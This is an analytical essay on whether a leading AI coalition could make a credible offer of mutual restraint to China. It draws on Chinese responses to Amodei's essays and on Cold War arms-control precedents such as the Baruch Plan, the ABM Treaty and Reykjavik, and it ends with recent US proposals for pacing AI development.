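Beijing has reason to doubt the first two beliefs because a coalition that is far ahead needs a deal less, and because the offer has no clear trigger. Chhabra (2025) wants the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", which doesn't specify when the lead would be large enough to offer a deal. The third belief may be the hardest for Beijing to accept, because some of the strategy's supporters hope it will bring democracy to China.

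### "Eternal 1991" as heard in Beijing

*The Hopium Wars* quotes a sentence in which Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991" and for "Fukuyama's dreams" to come true. He is presumably thinking of the peaceful end of the Cold War, but 1991 was also the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up into 15 countries. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested in 1989 that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government.

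Chinese leaders see the Soviet collapse of 1991 as the disaster they most need to avoid. In a leaked speech from soon after he took over the Party in 2012, Xi blamed the Soviet party's collapse on a loss of conviction and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist.

Amodei's later writing would not reassure Chinese planners. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggests that autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. He presents this as a stronger version of his position and doesn't commit himself to it, but that caveat would give them little comfort.

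Language that Western readers would probably take as courteous can sound hostile in Beijing. Anthropic writes that it respects the Chinese people and that its concern is with authoritarian systems such as the Party's. But the Party claims to represent the people, and in September 2020 Xi said the Chinese people would never accept any attempt to separate them from the Party.

Party leaders since Mao have warned of "peaceful evolution", a Western plan to end communism by gradual influence instead of war. One American supporter's account of the entente plan would confirm that fear. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, expects China to end its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India in exchange for the benefits of AI. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr speaks only for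 himself and goes further than Amodei, but in his version China gives up competing before it faces the challenge to its political system.

The Party could lose control even if the coalition meant to leave it alone. Chan reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers currently worry most about AI's political and social effects, including a mass movement powerful enough to topple the Party. A deal that gave hundreds of millions of Chinese people access to foreign AI services could make such a movement more likely. The Party faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when it accepted the internet but built filters to control it. It might accept AI if it could filter that too, but Amodei's hope for channels of information that autocracies can't block suggests that the coalition might not allow this.

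Fingar and Lampton (2023), two American specialists on China, consider the word "autocracy" accurate but more misleading than helpful, because it makes everything China does look like part of a crusade to preserve the regime and thwart the United States. If they are right, the coalition may not need to remove every conceivable threat to Party rule. Chinese leaders also want growth and better technology, and have accepted some political risk in the past to get them.

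### Chinese replies to Amodei

The 2024 essay seems to have drawn little official comment in China. The September 2026 essay drew several replies within two days, probably because Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter restrictions on China at the same time. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres as well as chip sales.

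Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, claimed that Amodei really wanted to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance.

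Chinese writers had been making similar complaints for some time. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* cites CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from communist countries, including China. An account from Fudan University describes how American controls expanded from measures against particular companies in Trump's first term to a permanent system under Biden. In China-US Focus, Zhang Monan of a Beijing research institute blames a "tech-political complex" of Silicon Valley's right wing and the Trump administration for pushing a technological blockade.

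The Decoder, a Western technology site, had shared this Chinese interpretation in June, when its article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described Amodei's proposed coalition as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

State media would probably have attacked the September essay whether Beijing was willing to accept restraint or determined to race, so their articles reveal little about what Chinese leaders believe. A personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is more informative. He wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that the online response was overwhelmingly supportive. Liu works for a competitor and his readers do not represent China as a whole,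 but Beijing would probably ask people like him whether an American safety proposal was sincere.

Many people in China don't share the fear behind the proposal. Chan reports that Chinese companies think AI is still a long way from improving itself faster than people can control, and that Chinese policymakers seem to agree. If they see no emergency, they will see a request to slow down as a request to stop catching up. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the American companies calling for restraint were still expanding their computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

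Some of the replies left room for a deal. China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper also wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety means while Washington restricts its access to compute.

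Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, suggests in a reader's letter (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026)) that the two sides begin with what both stand to lose. That would make an offer easier to accept in public, but it would not make either side more likely to keep to it.

### Libya, Ukraine and Iran

A Chinese planner who doubted the offer could point to several countries that gave up weapons or dangerous technology and later regretted it.

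| Agreement | What the country gave up | What it received | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2003 | Its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | Relief from sanctions and an end to its isolation | NATO bombed government forces during the uprising of 2011, and rebels killed the country's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Ukraine's roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, left over from the Soviet Union | Russian, American and British promises to respect its borders | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
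| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Most of Iran's enriched uranium and many of its centrifuges | Relief from sanctions | The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying |

Libya is the most alarming precedent for a government worried about its survival. Western governments may have been sincere when Gaddafi agreed to give up his weapons programmes in 2003. They dealt with him for more than seven years, then turned on him when his own people rebelled and he used force against them. China abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, then objected that NATO had gone beyond that mandate.

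But Libya never had a nuclear weapon, so NATO could bomb it at little risk. China has hundreds, and the coalition isn't asking it to give them up. Fearon's argument that AI won't end the threat of nuclear retaliation should therefore reassure Beijing. Amodei is less sure, because he thinks powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Chinese leaders can read his essays too, and if he is right, a large enough lead would leave China much closer to Libya's position.

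Ukraine's case shows how little a written assurance protects a country when nobody has to enforce it. The United States and Britain had promised to respect Ukraine's borders but not to fight for them, and when Russia broke its own promise, they sent weapons and money, not troops. Because Russia broke the promise, the case is weak evidence about American honesty. China gave Ukraine a separate assurance in December 1994, so Chinese diplomats know from experience how limited such documents are.

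The Iran nuclear deal is the closest precedent for an AI agreement. Iran accepted limits on a technology with peaceful and military uses, let inspectors check them, and received economic benefits in return. A new American president then pulled out of the deal, and China, which had also signed it, could not save it.

China could punish a broken promise far more severely than Iran could, for instance by withholding the rare earths that American factories need. If both countries had accepted limits, it could also resume its own AI development. But both threats would weaken if the coalition found other suppliers and moved further ahead. (Any such list is one-sided, of course, because promises that governments keep rarely become famous.)

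### Gestures that would tell Beijing something

The coalition could try to earn China's trust before asking for it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains how in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate as long as the other side does, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit the other side's cooperation. Both will claim to be trustworthy, so the claim doesn't help tell them apart. A gesture is informative only if an untrustworthy state would be less likely to make it, usually because such a state would lose too much by doing so. Kydd calls these gestures costly signals.

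His main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. If the Soviet Union had been planning to attack Western Europe, it would have wanted to keep those tanks.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the coalition is trustworthy. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the choice of gesture matters.

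| Gesture | A trustworthy coalition makes it | An untrustworthy coalition makes it | Beijing's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a hotline for AI incidents | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| Selling China second-rate chips | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| Admitting Chinese inspectors to its largest data centres | 50% | 10% | 68% |

A hotline helps any government that wants to avoid an accidental war, so Beijing learns nothing about American intentions from it. Selling chips gives up some of the American advantage, but a government that wanted to keep China dependent might do it too, as Lutnick's remark about addiction suggested. Beijing would learn more if the United States admitted inspectors, because they might discover a secret attempt to win the race.

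By this test, Biden gave Xi a weak assurance. According to Chinese accounts of their meetings, he said the United States did not seek to change China's system, but he gave up nothing by saying so. A law forbidding American agencies to use AI to bypass Chinese censorship would be far more convincing, because a government that hoped to bring down the Party would want to keep that option. Such a law would also offend many Americans, including some who support the entente strategy.

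A gesture can also be too risky. Giving China the parameters of its best models would certainly send a signal, but a trustworthy government in Washington would refuse because China might be determined to race. Kydd suggests choosing a gesture small enough for a trustworthy state to risk and large enough to put off an untrustworthy one. Such a gesture becomes harder to find as the lead grows. Giving up three months of progress is a serious sacrifice for a coalition eight months ahead, but a coalition three years ahead could do it while still planning to dominate China.

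Even a perfect signal would show only what the current American government wants, not what a later one will want. The coalition would therefore need to make breaking its promise difficult or damaging to its own interests.

### Tying the leader's hands

The simplest way to make the offer credible is to deliver some benefits in advance, since the coalition can't break a promise it has already carried out. This works best for knowledge, such as a drug formula or a method for making AI safer, because nobody can take it back once Chinese researchers have it. Chips are a weaker guarantee because they wear out and newer ones outperform them. Chipmaking machines need regular servicing from their makers, which Anthropic also wants to restrict. The coalition would also hesitate to hand over chips or the machines that make them, since both could help China catch up.

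Reciprocal limits on compute would address the shift in power directly. If both sides stopped expanding the computing power they use to train AI, the coalition's advantage would grow more slowly, and the coalition would have less reason to demand new terms. The effect would depend on the type of limit. A coalition with 16 times China's compute would keep that ratio under a freeze, but would have to switch off 15 of every 16 chips if both sides were capped at China's current level. Better algorithms would still let both sides get more from the same hardware.

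The coalition could break a limit in a day if it already owned the extra chips and had merely agreed not to use them. If it had instead agreed not to build the data centres, China would probably have many months of warning.

The two sides could also monitor certain data centres jointly, using inspectors or sealed equipment to record how much computing is done there. Chinese inspectors could then see if the coalition was preparing to break its limits. But they could do little about it, and the host government could expel them, as North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002. A stronger arrangement would require both governments to approve each large training run, and would put the data centre in a neutral country so that neither could easily seize it. But each side would still worry about the other stealing its models, and neither could be sure that there was no second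 data centre elsewhere.

A treaty ratified by the Senate would be better evidence of American intentions than a president's promise, because a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to spend years winning over 67 senators. But ratification makes leaving only a little harder. Presidents have withdrawn from ratified arms-control treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without asking the Senate. Beijing benefited from this power in 1978, when Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan to establish relations with China. Senator Barry Goldwater sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had needed the Senate's consent.

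A treaty could require several years' notice of withdrawal, instead of the six months the missile treaty required. This would help if both sides observed the notice period and AI advanced slowly enough for the longer notice to be useful.

Allies or an international body could hold some of the guarantees. The Dutch government, for example, might promise that its companies would keep servicing machines in China as long as inspectors reported that China was complying, even if Washington objected. But the United States can put pressure on the guarantors too. European governments wanted to preserve the Iran deal after 2018, but the French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there because of American sanctions. The Chinese state company that took over its share withdrew the following year. Fudan University's account describes American chip controls reaching further into other countries,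 so Beijing would expect Washington to put similar pressure on the guarantors.

An international body would be more independent if it owned something China needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose ordinary suppliers cut them off. A similar reserve of computing power could run medical research for China even if relations with Washington collapsed, though it would be too small to protect China from a much stronger coalition.

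The Toda Peace Institute argues that countries are more likely to accept rules they helped to write, which is a good reason to include China from the beginning. It also notes that in 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. A Chinese planner might see that as another reason to doubt the offer. An international body can report that a great power has broken its promise, but can't force it to comply.

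Staged exchange is meant to work without an enforcer. The two sides divide a large bargain into small steps, and each takes its next step only after the other has completed its previous one. Suppose the coalition could gain 100 by taking everything China offers and giving nothing back. If the two sides split the exchange into 20 equal steps, the coalition could gain only 5 by cheating at any one step, and it would lose what it expected to gain from the remaining steps. It should therefore continue as long as future cooperation is worth more than 5 to it.

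In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to a roughly step-by-step exchange, in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for regular deliveries of fuel oil and, eventually, two nuclear reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule, North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, and the agreement began to collapse in late 2002. Small steps limit what each side loses if an arrangement fails, but they also give both sides many chances to fall behind, complain and retaliate. The last step is a particular problem because neither side has future cooperation to lose by cheating, so an open-ended exchange is safer.

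### Why the guarantees have to come before the lead

The importance of timing is clearest in a staged exchange. While the race is close, the coalition might value China's future restraint at 30 and the gain from cheating at only 5. Once it has a decisive lead, that restraint might be worth only 3, less than the gain from cheating, so the coalition would stop even though China had kept every promise. It makes little sense to start such an exchange after the lead is decisive, because both sides could see that the coalition had no reason to continue.

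The other devices have a similar weakness. The coalition has to agree to compute limits, foreign inspectors and long notice periods, and it will accept them most readily while it still needs something from China. They also work partly because breaking them has consequences for the coalition. If the coalition expels Chinese inspectors when it is eight months ahead, China can restart its own programme with a fair chance of catching up, but if the lead is three years, the inspectors' warning may be of no practical use. Compute limits can even prevent the lead from becoming decisive, but they have to start before that point.

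Promises to share medicines or not to invade could wait, because the coalition would have reason to keep them even with a decisive lead.

If China is determined to race, early compute limits and chip deliveries could shrink the coalition's lead. Monitoring and small, matched steps carry less risk because the coalition can stop as soon as it detects cheating. That makes them the most sensible measures to start with while Beijing's intentions are unclear.

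## What happened when earlier rivals offered restraint from strength?

During the Cold War, American presidents made the Soviet Union several offers that resemble parts of the entente strategy. In two of the five described below, the United States would have made its own concession only at the end, and the Soviet Union accepted neither. Two others were open while the United States was still building the weapons concerned, and both led to treaties. The fifth, which Amodei uses as a comparison, led to an international agency but no limits on Soviet weapons.

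### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. According to his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators. No country could use a veto to escape punishment.

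Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time from the National Library of New Zealand. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the next six months as a debate in name only. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. Token debate continued into 1948, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

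The order of steps in Baruch's plan mattered because either side could walk away partway through. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Moscow had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

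The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier American draft, would have partly addressed this by spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no side would be helpless if the arrangement collapsed. Baruch kept that idea, but under his plan the United States would still have given up its bombs only as the last step.

Better terms would probably have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports Gromyko's opinion, four decades later, that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew that Truman would keep his own weapons. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe think the administration had lost hope of agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin therefore resembles a determined China, so his refusal is weak evidence about how a willing one would respond.

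The episode is better evidence of how leaders judge their own lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, described the gap in 1948 as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested a bomb the next year. Zaidi and Dafoe think this overconfidence made American officials less worried about an arms race and therefore less interested in preventing one. The monopoly also led several American generals to favour attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten war. Overconfidence may also have helped prevent an attack, since officials who expected to stay ahead saw no need to hurry.

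### Atoms for Peace, 1953

By December 1953 the Soviet Union had its own nuclear bombs, but the American arsenal was far larger. That month President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would share it out for electricity, medicine and farming. The offer combined these benefits with a little restraint, because nobody could use the agency's material in a bomb. Eisenhower thought the proposal's great virtue was that it could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection.

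Moscow saw the offer as a distraction from disarmament. In April 1954 foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov argued that such small contributions would not reduce the material going into weapons, and that power stations would produce more weapons material as a by-product, according to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a declassified account from 1956. He was right about the by-product, because uranium reactors make plutonium. He wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons before any talks on peaceful uses. In August the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the latest Soviet note 99 per cent negative, according to Papers Past's *Report On Talks With Soviet*.

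Washington told Moscow in July that it felt free to set up the agency without Soviet participation. In September Moscow said it was willing to keep talking, and by the end of November it had dropped the ban as a condition. The whole Soviet bloc then voted for the agency at the United Nations, as Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal* (1955) reports. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives a plausible reason: the Soviet government hoped for influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide.

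This supports one part of Amodei's plan, since the Soviet Union, a holdout, joined when the alternative was exclusion. But it gave up no weapons by joining. An American assessment, in a database run by the human-rights group ICAAD, concluded that Moscow cooperated on peaceful uses but declined to pool weapons material. In the negotiations, the Soviet Union backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards, the checks meant to keep civilian material out of bombs. The number of nuclear weapons grew from under 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

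Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, 33 months after the first Soviet-American talks on it. The agency later became the world's nuclear inspector, so Atoms for Peace eventually helped restrain some countries. But it also helped at least one country, India, build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. A coalition that shares chips and models in return for membership would run a similar risk, and the main rival might accept the benefits without changing its military plans.

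### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty, 1969 to 1972

In 1969 President Nixon asked Congress for Safeguard, a system of interceptors to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had already begun to build defences around Moscow, but American technology was more advanced. National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* reports that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger at first wanted a real defence against accidental or small attacks. (The archive, at George Washington University, publishes declassified documents.)

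Safeguard became more useful as something to trade. In January 1970 the US State Department advised that taking "another step" with the system would somewhat improve America's bargaining power. Congress had little enthusiasm for the system itself. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the end of the talks, admit that the full version could never have passed and that even a reduced one drew support mainly as a "bargaining chip".

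In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, saw no reason to limit missile defences and told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. A few years later, Soviet negotiators were keen on a treaty that limited only defences. Fear of a superior American system probably explains much of the change, though the Soviet system was also performing badly and expanding it would have been ruinously expensive.

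The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks lasted 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. They ended with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two defended sites and had no end date. The other agreement froze certain offensive missiles for five years, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*.

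The Americans bargained while they were still building, so Moscow could find out what they would accept in return for limiting their shield before it worked. The concession was also unusually easy for Washington, because Congress didn't want to pay for the system. A coalition would find it much harder to give up AI systems that were already making it rich and powerful.

Washington kept MIRVs, the weapon in which it had the more valuable lead. These are sets of warheads that ride on one missile and hit separate targets. The briefing notes count it as a success that the agreements stopped some Soviet programmes without affecting American work on MIRVs. But the American lead lasted about five years. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and American planners then spent years worrying that a Soviet first strike could destroy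 their silos. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a working paper on the talks, calls the failure to limit these weapons "the MIRV Mistake". In AI, the coalition would be similarly tempted to exempt whatever it did best.

### NATO's dual-track decision, 1979

NATO's offer of December 1979 differs from the others because the Soviet Union was ahead in the weapons concerned. It was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe, and NATO had no land-based missiles of similar range there. NATO (1979) presented its plan as a response to the continuing build-up of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

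Under the two-track plan, the United States would deploy 572 missiles in Western Europe from December 1983 and negotiate in the meantime. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists them as 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles. NATO said it was willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment in return for a concrete agreement, according to European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019). Moscow therefore had four years' notice of what NATO would deploy and how to prevent it.

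Soviet leaders saw the decision as a dangerous escalation. They had offered to freeze the SS-20 force at 120 missiles if NATO turned down the American missiles. The Pershing II worried them most because it could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* notes that the missile's ability to hit "time-urgent targets", meaning Soviet missile sites, suggests NATO planners may have considered striking first. Later that month, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Some in Moscow felt after NATO's decision that they had nothing left to lose by invading, according to the National Security Archive, though the invasion also had other causes.

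Talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan proposed that NATO cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind, so the Soviets would have given up existing weapons in exchange for ones NATO had not yet built. In November 1983, as the first Pershings arrived in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, which began that March. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The signing came six years after the first session and eight years after NATO's decision.

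### Reykjavik, 1986

A year before that treaty, Reagan made Gorbachev an offer much more like the one the coalition would make later. The United States was developing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles that would rely partly on weapons in space. The United States led the Soviet Union in the technology but was many years from having a working shield. Reagan promised to share the shield once it worked.

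Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish most or all of their nuclear weapons. Under the American formula, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory during that time, and neither man gave way. They spent less than two and a half hours in their last session, according to the times in the US State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986).

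Gorbachev did not trust Washington's promise to share the shield, telling Reagan, "I don't believe you're going to share it", according to a newspaper account quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*. He also pointed out that the United States wouldn't even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. If Washington delayed or broke its promise, it could strike first and use the shield against whatever Soviet missiles survived. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says his main suspicion was that the programme would enable such a first strike.

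Reagan was probably sincere, but he had to leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could finish a shield. Gorbachev would have been relying on presidents he had never met, which is one form of the commitment problem. Gorbachev's remark about dairies also applies to the coalition, because Chinese officials who can't buy the best chips today have the same reason to doubt a promise of far more valuable technology later.

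The offer did not stay open for long. According to the National Security Archive, notes of a Politburo meeting on 30 October show that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula for SDI research. But the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and the American military objected even to giving up ballistic missiles alone. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to settle the issue of missiles in Europe separately from SDI. The resulting treaty covered weapons that both countries already had and could destroy in front of inspectors, and it didn't depend on either country sharing missile defenses.

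### Why did Moscow sign in 1987?

Supporters of the entente strategy can cite the INF Treaty as proof that pressure works. The European Leadership Network credits the treaty to NATO's combination of missile deployment and talks. Before NATO chose this approach, Moscow had offered only to freeze its missiles, but it eventually accepted terms very close to Reagan's 1981 proposal. Moscow also agreed to resume talks two months before Gorbachev took power, so even the old leadership had found that walking out didn't remove the Pershing missiles.

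The other explanation is that Moscow changed. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and more on reforming the economy, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. He also dropped his predecessors' demand for compensation for British and French missiles and let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Many American officials dismissed his 1986 proposal as propaganda, although Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). Those officials nearly made the mistake of distrusting a willing rival.

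Neither NATO's missiles nor Gorbachev's aims alone explain the agreement. After the missiles arrived, Moscow stayed away from the talks for more than a year instead of settling quickly. Gorbachev might have given up the SS-20s even if NATO had nothing to trade, since he later cut the Soviet army without asking for anything in return, but his generals would have found that much harder to accept. Most likely, the missiles gave Gorbachev something to bargain for, and his predecessors would have refused the same bargain. The change in Moscow probably mattered more than the missiles. The confrontation may even have delayed an agreement by convincing older Soviet leaders that Washington had chosen permanent hostility.

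If pressure was the main reason the Soviet Union signed the 1987 INF Treaty, the coalition should keep building its lead until Beijing gives in. If the main reason was Gorbachev himself, a lead may protect the coalition for years without persuading a determined China to settle, because that would require leaders with different aims. Such leaders are less likely to emerge in Beijing, where officials remember that Gorbachev's party lost power four years after he signed the treaty.

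Whichever explanation is right, NATO's basic terms had been public since 1981, so Gorbachev did not have to wait for the alliance to decide what it wanted. Otherwise, Western governments would have had to agree on an offer among themselves after he came to power, when several of their publics were bitterly divided over the missiles.

### Offers that waited and offers that stayed open

| Case | Who was ahead | When the United States would make its concession | Length of talks | Result |
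|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States, with a monopoly | After the controls were working | 6½ months | No agreement |
| Atoms for Peace | United States, with a far larger arsenal | Once the agency existed | 33 months | An agency, but no limits on Soviet weapons |
| Safeguard | United States in technology; Soviet Union had begun building | When both signed, with construction under way | 30 months | ABM Treaty |
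| Dual-track decision | Soviet Union, in this type of missile | Whenever both agreed, before or after deployment | 6 years, or 8 from the decision | INF Treaty |
| Sharing SDI | United States, in technology | After the shield worked | 2 days | No agreement |

Both offers that left the American concession until last failed, while both that were open during the buildup led to treaties. This suggests that timing mattered, but five cases are too few to establish it. Stalin would probably have refused any offer acceptable to the United States in 1946. At Reykjavik the immediate dispute was about testing SDI, and a more believable promise to share it might not have settled that.

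The balance of power also differed. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable nuclear forces, and in 1979 NATO was catching up. The successful offers may have worked because neither side could expect to dominate the other. The entente strategy assumes that China will accept limits once it has lost all hope of winning the competition, but no rival in the five cases accepted limits for that reason. The Baruch Plan came closest to testing this because the American nuclear monopoly was complete, but Stalin correctly expected to end it.

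An open offer may do nothing to calm a dangerous confrontation until the other side wants to accept it. NATO deployed its missiles despite the offer, and in November 1983 a NATO exercise that rehearsed nuclear war alarmed some Soviet officials. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to disaster.

### From missiles to AI

Cold War treaties limited things that the other side could count. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a missile being crushed. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their images don't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or running an online shop. A government that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy. Even for nuclear weapons, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring in 1946 could have given Washington enough information without exposing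 the Soviet Union to attack, and AI would probably make that problem worse.

A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, so it can stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent in AI, so a government that accepts a limit may always wonder what the next level of capability would have given it.

AI also differs in its pace. The ABM Treaty took 30 months to negotiate, which is longer than even the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for and about four to seven times the present lead by most measurements. It is also longer than the 23 months between Amodei's October 2024 essay, in which he wanted the democracies to scale quickly, and the one in which he wanted them to slow down. An AI treaty that took as long might limit systems that were obsolete by the time anyone signed it. Governments can sometimes move faster, as when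 American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks in July 1963, though they had been discussing a ban since 1958.

Some differences from 1946 could make a deal on AI easier. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and that their interests conflicted less. The claim about interests, made before the main chip controls, now looks optimistic.

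Private companies might be the largest complication for Washington. Nixon could trade away the Safeguard missile defense system because the government was the only customer, and contractors could not sell interceptors to anyone else. AI companies have millions of other customers. Before offering China a limit on AI, Washington would need the legal power to impose it on companies whose revenue depends on exceeding it. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask whether it had that power. Soviet negotiators rarely had to ask this about missiles, so the history of those talks offers little guidance.

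## How can a lead be paired with a standing offer?

In 1979 NATO told Moscow what it would deploy, when deployment would start and what kind of agreement would stop it. Similarly, under a hedged AI strategy, the coalition would keep building or protecting its lead while offering stated terms of mutual restraint that Beijing could accept at any time.

A standing offer exists only if Beijing could accept it. The terms have to be public, or at least shared with the Chinese government, so that its officials know what they would be signing. Someone in Washington needs the authority to sign and the power to make American companies comply. Each side also needs a way to check whether the other is complying. A government's statement that it is open to talks on AI safety, even if sincere, is not an offer because it gives China no terms to accept.

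The coalition would also have to decide which parts of its lead to keep, when the restraint begins, what happens if China refuses or cheats, and when the offer expires. American writers published several plans in 2025 and 2026 that answer some of these questions in detail and leave others unanswered.

### The plans of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing that automation, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

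*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, makes 23 recommendations. They include extending the American lead, paying for better verification and using the official talks with China to "create option value" for cooperation. The paper also recommends that the government write guidelines for pacing in advance, but not that the government or the companies commit to following them, so the plan would prepare an offer to China without making one.

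AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that Washington slow American companies by law and then try to turn those rules into an international agreement. In the group's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, the countries coordinate before the United States regulates seriously at home. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), that plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

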